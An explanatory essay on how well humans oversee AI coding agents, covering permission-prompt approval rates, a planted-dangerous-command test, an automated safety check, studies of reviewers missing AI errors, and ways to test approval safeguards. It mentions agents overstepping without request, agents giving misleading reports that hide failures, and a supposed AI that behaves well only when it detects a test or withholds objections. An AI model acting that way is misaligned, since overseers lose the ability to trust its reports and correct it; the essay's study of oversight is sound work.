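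In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August it put the figure at 97%, so refusals had fallen from 7% to 3% in under five months. The agent may have proposed fewer bad commands, or users may have become less attentive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off, and nearly half of active command-line users had set up a rule that approves certain commands automatically. People probably silence routine prompts first, so the remaining prompts should deserve more refusals. The fall in refusals is therefore weak evidence that users became less attentive.

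### Why users reject 39% of plans

Users reject plans much more often than single commands. Anthropic reported in August that users reject 39% of plans, and took this as a sign that they scrutinize plans more. That is probably right, since people who reject so many plans have presumably read some of them. But most of these rejections may have nothing to do with danger. Users can choose to keep planning when they want a better version, and they may do so because they prefer a different tool or want a smaller change.

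Suppose an agent plans to redesign a shop's website, and one step deletes old customer records that the shop needs. The owner rejects the plan because she dislikes the new page layout. The agent changes the layout but keeps the deletion, and she approves the new version. She has rejected half of the plans she saw, but the agent still deletes the records. If users rejected 39% of all versions for reasons like hers, whether or not the plan was dangerous, they would approve a dangerous plan after an average of 1.6 attempts.

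The count can also miss real scrutiny. Users can open a plan in a text editor, remove a dangerous step and approve the rest, which presumably counts as an approval.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that the developers kept control of agents partly by working out plans with them. Rejecting a plan at this stage can be useful even if the plan was safe, because it makes clear what the user wants before the agent starts. But we can't tell from such rejections how many dangerous plans users catch.

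People who take an active part in planning may still adopt the choices an agent favors. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts studied a dataset with a coding agent and recommended a policy. At several points the analysts had to choose between two reasonable options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favor. The analysts didn't know this. On questions of method, they picked an option 86% of the time when the agent favored it and 14% of the time when the agent favored the other, so the coin flip determined roughly 72% of these choices.

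Neither option was bad, so the trial didn't test whether the analysts could catch errors. But it does cast doubt on approvers' accounts of their decisions. More than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when they explained their choices.

Measuring how often users catch dangerous plans would require planting dangerous steps in plans. Anthropic has run this kind of test with single commands.

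### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the text of the prompt had changed. Of the testers, 143 refused, a detection rate of 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

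Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts. They may have grown tired, or a long run of harmless prompts may have made them expect another, much as people miss more targets when targets are rare. Fatigue can't be the main problem, though, since even fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. The earlier prompts also may not have caused the decline. Unless the company randomly chose when each tester saw a dangerous command, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through them fastest.

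Anthropic also gave the same commands to the automated check in Claude Code's "auto mode", which replaces most permission prompts. A second AI model reads the user's messages and the proposed action, and decides whether to block it. Anthropic hides the agent's own explanations from this model so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that it allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

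| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

An organization might hope to do better by requiring both approvals, so that a command goes ahead only if the person and the check both allow it. Together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands. That is 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. In general,

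gain from adding a person = share of bad proposals the check misses × share of those that the person catches.

Here the gain is 11.0% × 5.2%, or about 0.6 percentage points. If the testers had caught the commands that the check missed at their overall rate, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 instead of six. Apparently those commands were also harder for people to recognize. Because six is a small number, the true share caught could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%, but even 11% would have raised the total only to about 90%.

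The combined detection rate also depends on whether a person can overrule the check when it blocks a command. If people could do so, and paid no more attention to a blocked command than to an ordinary one, they would let through 800 of the 937, and the rate would drop to 13%. A warning would probably make them more careful, but Anthropic doesn't rely on that when an agent tries to send code or secrets to an outside destination. The user can't approve this within auto mode, and has to leave the mode or run the command by hand.

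Simon Willison, an independent developer, accepted that the check is better than constant requests for approval but pointed out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

### How much to infer from the 13.6%

The testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. A person may not care if a command would delete everything in a borrowed test environment. Developers protecting their own files might refuse more often. But the testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than a developer working alone.

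Each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment measured how often the group noticed but not how much individual testers differed. Perhaps every tester had about a 14% chance of noticing, or perhaps one in seven read every prompt and the rest read none. In the second case, a company could solve much of the problem by identifying the careful people and sending the prompts to them.

Anthropic didn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so nobody can calculate their discrimination. If they refused 3% of ordinary commands, as Claude Code's users do, their *d′* was about 0.8, which is poor but better than guessing. If they refused 13.6% of them, their *d′* was zero.

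The experiment helps to interpret the 97% approval rate. If ordinary users caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, as in the experiment, and never refused anything else, a 3% refusal rate would mean that 22% of all commands were dangerous, which isn't believable. Most refusals in ordinary use must therefore have other reasons, such as the user not wanting a harmless command.

In March, Anthropic had published both error rates for the automated check. The check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Users who know what they asked for should be well placed to catch this mistake. The August experiment gave testers little chance to use such knowledge, because the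 commands were plainly dangerous and the projects weren't their own. It may therefore underestimate what real users could add to the check.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify making auto mode the default. It also decided which commands counted as clearly dangerous, but a favorable choice of commands would not easily explain a gap as wide as that between 14% and 89%. The company has also published less favorable conclusions about auto mode, which it described in March as "arguably a regression" for people who carefully check every action. In August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

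### Code that passes its tests

Judging an agent's finished work is harder than refusing an obviously destructive command, because a flaw may be invisible until the user looks for it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two more, it had a visible defect, which made an automatic test fail. In the other two, it had a silent defect, so it passed the test but broke a written requirement. For example, one program with a silent defect added up a member's charges but failed to subtract refunds. The instructions warned that the test covered only basic functions.

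Of the 72 tasks, 71 had usable results, and the programmers fixed the silent defect in 28 of those (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix it, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. They were hardly more confident when they had fixed the defect, so an approver's confidence is nearly useless as evidence. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful. The 16 programmers who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a point more thorough on the task where they succeeded. They also spent longer on the tasks where they succeeded, an average of 10.8 minutes against 5.8, though the repair must have taken some of that time.

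Few of the failures came from not checking at all:

| What the programmer did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two defects without going through all these steps. The largest group of missed defects came from programmers who reran the supplied example, or asked the agent to check its own code without naming anything to look for. Rerunning the billing example, for instance, could not reveal that the program ignored refunds. In five cases, the programmer produced output that revealed the defect but misread it.

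Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

The programmers also improved, from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after seeing which of their first solutions were wrong. They checked about as often as before, but their tests were better targeted. One of them recalled suspecting a trap, which was sensible because two-thirds of the tasks in the experiment contained a defect. That suspicion would probably fade in ordinary work, where defects are rarer.

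Alertness after a visible failure may fade very quickly. When a silent defect came straight after a task with a visible failure, the programmers fixed 12 of 24. When a correct task came in between, they fixed only one of 11. Those 11 tasks came from just six people, and the silent defects varied greatly in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Overall, though, programmers did no better on silent defects that came after the visible failure than on those that came before it (40% and 39%), so this is only weak evidence of an effect. If the effect is real, an approver who has just caught a planted error will be unusually alert for the next proposal, and a tester who plants errors close together will overestimate her usual alertness.

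### Correcting an AI's grades and figures

Two larger experiments tested people who check an AI's answers. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with a score of 5 out of 10 and asked what score it deserved. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the score, and others that an AI system had. The score was always wrong by three points, because the student had either four of the five answers right and deserved 8, or one right and deserved 2. The teachers had a list of which answers were correct, so they needed only simple arithmetic to find the fair score.

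When the suggested score was too low, the teachers' own scores were off by an average of about 1.4 points if the suggestion was labeled as a colleague's and 1.6 if it was labeled as the AI's. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated the gap at 0.3 points, a 22% larger error with the AI label. When the suggested score was too high, the teachers were off by almost two points with either label. The difference between the labels wasn't statistically significant, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for low scores.

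The label mattered less than the suggestion. With either label, the teachers' scores were still off by roughly half or more of the original three-point error. Some of this may have been deliberate, since several teachers commented that they consider illness or a difficult home when they grade. That could explain generous scores for the student who deserved a 2, but hardly the low scores for the one who deserved an 8.

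The researchers attribute much of the label's effect to how competent the teachers thought the AI was. This part of the study is weaker, because the researchers asked about competence only after the grading, and the teachers may have adjusted their opinions to fit the grades they had given.

In the other experiment, *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Participants caught 82% of simple slips, such as a mistaken digit, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that could not be recognized without applying the reporting rules, even though the rules were on every screen. One correct figure took specialist knowledge to confirm,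 and 79% of participants rejected it.

Half of the participants had to type in the right number whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the other half. The extra work seems to have raised their threshold for rejecting a figure without making them worse at telling right from wrong. The higher threshold still does more harm than good when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. Claude Code's users have a similar small amount of extra work when they reject a plan, because they have to explain what to change.

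Participants who were skeptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. Early experience with the supposed AI made no difference. People whose first three figures were all right did about as well on the remaining seven as people whose first three were all wrong. Ten figures may be too few for trust to build up, whereas some of Anthropic's testers had seen 50 harmless prompts before the dangerous one.

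### Attention, ability and stakes

Anthropic's testers probably failed because they weren't paying enough attention, since the commands were clearly dangerous. An informal experiment supports this. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analyzed more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which people approve or refuse an agent's commands against the clock. The average player missed a third of the threats, but players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one to delete everything on the computer. They caught the rest because they knew what to look for and expected to find it, since about 34% of the commands were threats.

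The comparison slightly overstates the players' skill, because some of them refused nearly everything. About 35% caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. The game also attracted people who enjoy this kind of task. Even so, it is hard to believe that nearly nine in ten of Anthropic's testers would have missed the danger if someone had asked them to look for it.

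Attention isn't enough when the flaw is subtle. Nearly all of Dissanayake's programmers did some extra checking, but most still missed the defect. The people who checked emissions figures did far worse at applying the rules than at spotting a wrong digit. Beck and colleagues suspect that their participants were already trying hard, which would explain why a bonus for accuracy didn't help. These problems affected the teachers less, because somebody had already marked the answers for them. They seem to have given too much weight to a score they could easily have worked out themselves.

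A tester can plant both obvious and subtle flaws to find out why an approver misses bad proposals. An approver who misses the obvious flaws probably isn't looking. One who catches those but misses the subtle ones needs more knowledge or better evidence. A redesigned review screen might get an inattentive approver to look, but an approver who doesn't know the rules of emissions accounting, for example, would still need to learn them.

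The experiments leave the effect of stakes mostly unknown. One of the programmers told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks had felt unimportant and that they would have checked a serious one more. In the researchers' earlier interviews, regular AI users made similar remarks about their own work. But people may overestimate how careful they would be. The bonus for checking emissions figures was £0.75, and only the most accurate tenth of participants could win it, so its failure doesn't rule out an effect from larger stakes. The teachers earned a €0.50 donation to charity for completing the survey, whatever scores they gave.

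The best evidence from people protecting their own work comes from Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent did something about as harmful as deleting rows from a live database, or worse, without an explicit request from the user. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%. Some users therefore seem to approve serious damage to their own projects, or to have set up a rule that approved it for them. But users chose their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm. Anthropic also didn't report how many harmful actions users had refused, so their detection rate can't be calculated.

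## Measuring whether safeguards on AI plan approval work

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, and Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of planted commands, but a company can't learn from either figure how to get better decisions from its approvers. Designers have proposed several safeguards to make people think harder before they approve an AI's plan. The approver can list reasons against the plan or do a *pre-mortem*, which means imagining that the plan has already failed and explaining why. The company can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the plan, whether or not he believes the arguments. The approval screen can also display a warning that the AI makes mistakes.

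### Why feeling careful is poor evidence

Approvers can't reliably judge whether a safeguard helped, though asking them is the easiest way to evaluate it. An approver who misses a flaw usually doesn't know she missed it, so she can't take it into account. She remembers the effort she made and may mistake that for success.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who had reviewed AI plans with each of two safeguards and with none. When asked which version best supported critical thinking, all 12 named one of the safeguards. But in a larger experiment with 214 other people, neither safeguard significantly changed how many flaws people missed, compared with having none. People who had to use both safeguards rated them as more helpful than people who used only one did, but using both brought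 no significant improvement.

Ratings can also understate how well a safeguard works. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites experiments in which making people deliberate reduced their overreliance on AI, even though they liked the experience less. A company that kept only the safeguards its staff enjoyed might discard one that worked.

### The experiment

Suppose a company's engineers approve plans written by a coding agent, and the company wants to know whether a pre-mortem helps. It randomly assigns each engineer to spend two minutes before every decision either doing a pre-mortem or summarizing the plan. If the engineers chose their own group, the more careful ones might volunteer for the pre-mortem and make it look good. Without the summaries, a good result might show only that people do better when they have to spend longer on a plan.

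Both groups review a mixture of flawed plans and their sound twins, as in the treasurer's test. For example, a sound plan deletes old customer records after checking that the backup works, and its flawed twin deletes them without checking. The company records how many flawed plans and how many sound plans each group refuses, how long the reviews take, and what reasons the reviewers give. Whoever classifies the reasons shouldn't know which group gave them.

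The company should count engineers' decisions as well as their expressions of doubt. When the experts in *EduPanel* rated how far they agreed with the AI, they rated a planted error lower than a correct output 77% of the time. But they revised only 21% of their own scores where the AI was wrong, compared with 17% where it was right. A safeguard could likewise make engineers uneasy about a bad plan without making them reject it.

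The company also has to decide how many reviews it needs. Suppose engineers catch 20% of flaws without the pre-mortem, and the company wants to know whether the pre-mortem raises this to 40%. By convention, the trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of flawed-plan reviews needed in each group is then about

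*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two detection rates and 7.85 follows from the two conventions. Here *n* is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.24) / 0.04, or about 80. Telling 20% from 30% would take about 290.

The formula also assumes that the reviews are independent, so a different engineer should do each one, and the plans should vary.

### Warier without being better judges

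Suppose the results look like this:

| | Detection rate | False rejection rate | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the pre-mortem | 20% | 5% | 0.80 |
| With the pre-mortem | 40% | 20% | 0.59 |

The pre-mortem doubled the share of flaws caught, as the company could truthfully announce, but it also quadrupled false rejections. The engineers had become warier, and their *d′*, which measures how well people tell flawed plans from sound ones, had fallen. They would have done better by simply refusing more plans. At their original *d′* of 0.80, catching 40% of the flaws would have meant rejecting only about 15% of the sound plans.

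Overall accuracy would not show this. If half the plans in the test are flawed, the pre-mortem raises accuracy from 57.5% to 60% and looks mildly useful. If 2% are flawed, which is more like ordinary work, it lowers accuracy from 93.5% to 79.2%, even though the detection and false rejection rates are the same as before.

The company might still want the pre-mortem. Among 1,000 plans of which 20 are flawed, the engineers would catch eight flawed plans instead of four, and reject 196 sound plans instead of 49. That is about 37 extra false rejections for each extra flaw caught, which is worthwhile if the flaw would have destroyed the customer database and a false rejection wastes ten minutes. But telling engineers to be more suspicious might catch as many flaws with only about 23 extra false rejections for each extra flaw, and without the two-minute exercise.

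A trial with 80 flawed and 80 sound plans in each group would probably detect the rise in detection rate, but it couldn't establish that discrimination had fallen. The estimated change in *d′* would be about −0.2, with a plausible range from −0.9 to +0.5. To have a good chance of confirming a drop that small, the company would need roughly 1,700 plans of each kind in each group. A company with a smaller trial should report both rates and say that it doesn't know whether its engineers became better judges.

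In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants could override AI advice that was right 75% of the time. With one interface they overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice and 32.2% of the right advice. With another they overrode 35.4% and 22.6%. Those figures give a *d′* of about 0.3 and 0.4, so the interface changed how often people followed the AI much more than how well they told right advice from wrong. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) likewise found that people who used different AI designs had similar overall accuracy but required different amounts of evidence.

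European law may encourage safeguards that only make people warier. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses automation bias but not the opposite mistake of rejecting good output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that developers may therefore have an incentive to design systems that make people overcorrect.

### Better displays

Some researchers have tried to help approvers by changing what approvers see. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies run at Microsoft Research with a web-browsing agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

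In the first study, participants used the agent's existing display, a long list of its steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to find out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed.

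The researchers then tried three shorter displays. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They recognized 92%, 83% and 100% of right answers, respectively. But each display had its own set of questions, so the checklist's questions may have been easier.

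The final study balanced the questions and compared the existing display with a new interface built around the checklist. When participants caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77% instead of 73%, which the researchers don't consider a meaningful improvement. The breakdown is less encouraging still:

| | Old display | New interface |
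|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average confidence when approving a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The whole gain in accuracy came from two fewer false rejections. The interface didn't help people catch more errors, and they were more confident in the errors they approved. A company that measured only speed and confidence would have called the interface a success. Still, detecting 13 out of 24 errors is compatible with a true detection rate from about 33% to 74%, so the study could have missed a substantial benefit.

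### Prompts and warnings

Ghosh and colleagues' larger experiment is the closest to the one described above. In it, people reviewed AI plans for five writing tasks, along with the draft that followed from each plan. Two plans were sound, and three had a planted flaw, either a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. One safeguard asked people to identify an assumption behind a step of the plan. Another, much like a pre-mortem, asked them to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. Some people got both safeguards, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

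People who looked for assumptions missed significantly fewer flaws than people who imagined a failure. But no group differed significantly from the control group in how many flaws it missed or how many sound plans it rejected. The flawed and sound plans were also for different tasks, so they weren't two versions of the same plan.

The paper concludes that looking for assumptions worked best, but its statistical model appears to contradict this. In the model, people who looked for assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of judging a plan correctly. The model also shows people doing better on flawed plans than on sound ones, the reverse of the raw results. The model may have right and wrong answers swapped. If so, looking for assumptions did help, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

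Warnings take less of the approver's time than prompts, since the approver only has to read a sentence. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked people to play doctors and classify pictures of tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI suggested an answer for each of 60 pictures and was wrong about ten of them. In the first experiment, the wrong suggestions were all for pictures with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. The pictures with the opposite proportions make a fair comparison, because they were about as hard to classify and the AI was right about them.

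| Experiment | Warning | Wrong suggestions refused, without and with warning | Right suggestions refused on comparable pictures, without and with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of the AI's recommendations are wrong | 71%, 87% | 5%, 7% |
| 2 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | about 70%, 83% | 6%, 6% |
| 3 | Same as in experiment 2 | 65%, 68% | 3%, 5% |

In the first two experiments, people who read the warning caught more of the AI's mistakes and rejected few extra correct suggestions, which is what a good safeguard should achieve. In the first, their *d′* was about 2.6, compared with 2.2 for people who got no warning. But in the third experiment, the same warning as in the second made no significant difference while the AI was giving advice. People who had the AI and the warning got 32% of the critical pictures wrong, compared with 4% for a group that worked without the AI's suggestions,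 so they would have done much better on these pictures by ignoring the AI.

People who got no warning in the first experiment estimated afterwards that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time, close to the true figure of 17%. A warning that only tells people how often an AI fails may not help much if they can't tell when it is failing.

### Objectors and debate

*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research finding that people often struggle to argue for things they don't believe, and that their objections become superficial. An AI can keep producing objections for as long as needed. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which an AI devil's advocate improved groups' predictions of risk under certain conditions.

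But an AI objector will also find fault with sound plans. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, AI systems reviewed papers without planted errors, and a panel judged their objections. For the most advanced systems, the panel judged 3% of general objections to be false, but 30% of mathematical objections to astrophysics papers and 67% of those to machine-learning papers. An approver who can't follow the mathematics can't easily tell which objections to ignore. A trial of an AI objector therefore needs sound plans at least as much as flawed ones.

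It may help if the objector supplies evidence the approver can check. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several ways for an AI to help people check facts. Some helped most when the AI was right but did the most harm when it was wrong, so they brought no overall gain. One form of help raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right, without lowering accuracy where it was wrong. The researchers suggest that search results and evidence may remain useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them. Showing people an alternative answer doesn't seem to be enough. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw an AI's two best answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

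In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar area of science, before and after reading a debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one of the statements, accuracy didn't improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

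The starting figures are low because the researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the subject. The percentages suggest that only about 92 people judged the debates. If so, their final accuracy isn't clearly better than chance, though the improvement was statistically significant. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) provides further evidence. Its participants judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser, with 448 sessions of each kind. Hearing from a single adviser is closer to how people approve plans now, since the agent that wrote the plan usually also explains it.

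The display studies, the plan prompts and the warnings all measured false rejections. Carro and colleagues' accuracy figures don't show them separately, partly because a judge who must choose one of two statements can't reject both. Becoming warier therefore wouldn't change the result much. Debate experiments are a fairly clean test of discrimination for this reason, but they don't measure how many sound plans an approver would refuse after reading a debate. The COVID-19 study comes closer to measuring this because it counted how often people abandoned true answers as well as false ones.

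### Consequences nobody foresaw

Testers can plant only flaws they can describe, so an approver who catches every planted flaw might still approve a bad plan. For example, an agent might propose a small change to a hospital's scheduling software that makes another program drop appointments months later. If nobody had thought of that interaction, no tester would have planted it.

The tester can reuse real plans that later proved harmful. One possible source is Anthropic's log of incidents in which agents overstepped. She would show reviewers each plan as it stood at the time, without revealing the outcome, mixed in with similar plans that turned out well. She doesn't have to invent these cases, but they cover only harms that somebody noticed and traced back to a plan.

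However, a harmful plan isn't necessarily a bad proposal, because it may have been a reasonable risk given what anyone could have known. The tester could ask a panel that doesn't know the outcomes to decide which plans an approver should have refused. But the panel, like the approver, will clear any plan whose harm it couldn't foresee, so the test will again miss those plans.

Approvers can insist on a trial run, a backup or a way to undo the change, which can protect people even from harms the approvers don't foresee. A tester who doesn't know what might go wrong can still remove one of these precautions from a plan and see whether the approver asks for it.

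### Persuasive explanations

Flaws planted to test approvers tend to be crude. An AI's explanation of its own plan may be much harder to see through, because it can emphasize the benefits and omit unfavorable facts. According to Mitchell and colleagues, agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their own behavior, including reports that conceal failures.

Even an ordinary explanation can be too reassuring. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. One participant wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct".

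Tests of plan approval work best when testers plant slanted framing and omissions as well as mistakes. The tester can write several explanations for the same flawed plan. A neutral one states that the plan deletes the only copy of some records, a slanted one calls the deletion "removing redundant data", and a third leaves the deletion out. If reviewers catch the flaw 60% of the time with the neutral explanation and 25% with the slanted one, the framing has lowered detection by 35 percentage points. The version with the omission is fair only if reviewers can find the missing fact elsewhere, such as in the code. Omissions are worth testing in many trials, because the seven errors that every AI system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions.

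The sound version of each flawed plan needs a persuasive explanation too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI overseers, distinguishes two possible effects of a long and rigorous-looking explanation. It could make errors harder to detect, which would lower *d′*, or it could give reviewers more to doubt, so that they reject more work, whether sound or flawed. A tester who used persuasive explanations only for flawed plans couldn't tell these effects apart.

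Asking approvers for their reasons won't reliably reveal whether framing influenced them. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people judged AI debates about stories and explained their verdicts. For one story, about a diamond necklace, those who relied on physical evidence were right 29 times out of 34, while the others were right four times out of 16. But none of the kinds of evidence people relied on protected them from the biases the researchers were testing.

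A human tester may also be less persuasive than the AI, so she can ask an AI to write the most convincing explanation it can for each flawed plan. This at least tests approvers against how persuasive current models can be.

### An objector from the same AI

If the same AI model writes the plan and objects to it, the objector may miss the same flaws as the planner. If the planner is misleading the approver on purpose, the objector may also share its aims. An ordinary seeded-error test would not detect either problem. When a human tester removes a backup check from a plan, the model has no particular reason to miss the flaw, so its objections may look impressive.

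Some evidence supports using a different model. Together, the systems in Litvak's test caught 93 of the 100 planted errors, 22 more than the best one caught alone. Carro and colleagues set up panels of seven AI judges with opposing beliefs and let them deliberate. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than an incorrect one (16.5% against 8.6%). In panels of different models, the pattern reversed (11.1% against 27.8%).

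On the other hand, the debates that helped Carro and colleagues' human judges were between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Copies of a model can evidently disagree usefully when assigned opposite sides. But each debate had a true statement and a false one, so one copy always had a true statement to defend. An objector assigned to attack a plan still has to find out what is wrong with it.

A company can test whether a model's objections help reviewers reject bad plans by collecting flawed plans that the model wrote and failed to correct when asked to check them. It then randomly assigns reviewers to see objections from the same model, a different model, or neither. If the same model's objections help reviewers catch flaws planted by people but not the model's own flaws, they add little protection where the company needs it most. The test wouldn't rule out that the two models share a blind spot,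 or that an objector deliberately withholds objections.

### An AI that recognizes the test

An AI might write candid explanations when it detects a test and misleading ones otherwise. The approvers would then do well in the test because the AI had made their job easy. Similarly, an AI objector could raise its best objections only when it thinks it is being tested.

The problem doesn't arise if the tester writes the plans and explanations herself, because the AI's behavior plays no part in the test. If she wants realistic material from the AI, she can alter plans it wrote during ordinary work. Anthropic's test with altered permission prompts worked somewhat like this. To check an objector, the company can compare how often the objector objects to planted flaws and to similar flaws that people later found in ordinary plans. If it objects far more often to the planted flaws, it may be recognizing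 them as planted, though they may also be easier to spot.

None of these tests would catch an AI that misbehaves only in some rare situation the company has never seen. They measure how approvers respond to a given plan, so a good detection rate doesn't show how often the AI would submit such a plan or how well it would disguise it.

### What a deployer could report

A company that uses AI agents could publish its results in a short table. The numbers here are invented, and each row represents 80 reviews by different people using the safeguard:

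| What reviewers saw | Refused | Rate | Plausible range (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan with an openly destructive step | 72 of 80 | 90% | 81–96% |
| Plan with a missing precaution | 32 of 80 | 40% | 29–52% |
| Flawed plan with a slanted explanation | 16 of 80 | 20% | 12–30% |
| Sound plan | 8 of 80 | 10% | 4–19% |

A single average, 50% here, would hide differences in how often reviewers caught each flaw. The company should publish the same figures for reviewers without the safeguard, or readers can't tell whether it made a difference. It should also disclose what percentage of the test plans were flawed, because people catch a larger share of flaws when flaws are common. Finally, it should say whether the reviewers were the people who approve plans in its everyday work.

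The report needs a date and the name of the AI model that wrote the plans. Approvers who did well in March may have stopped reading their pre-mortem questions by October, and a new model may write longer and more convincing plans than the ones in the test. The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the approval screen.
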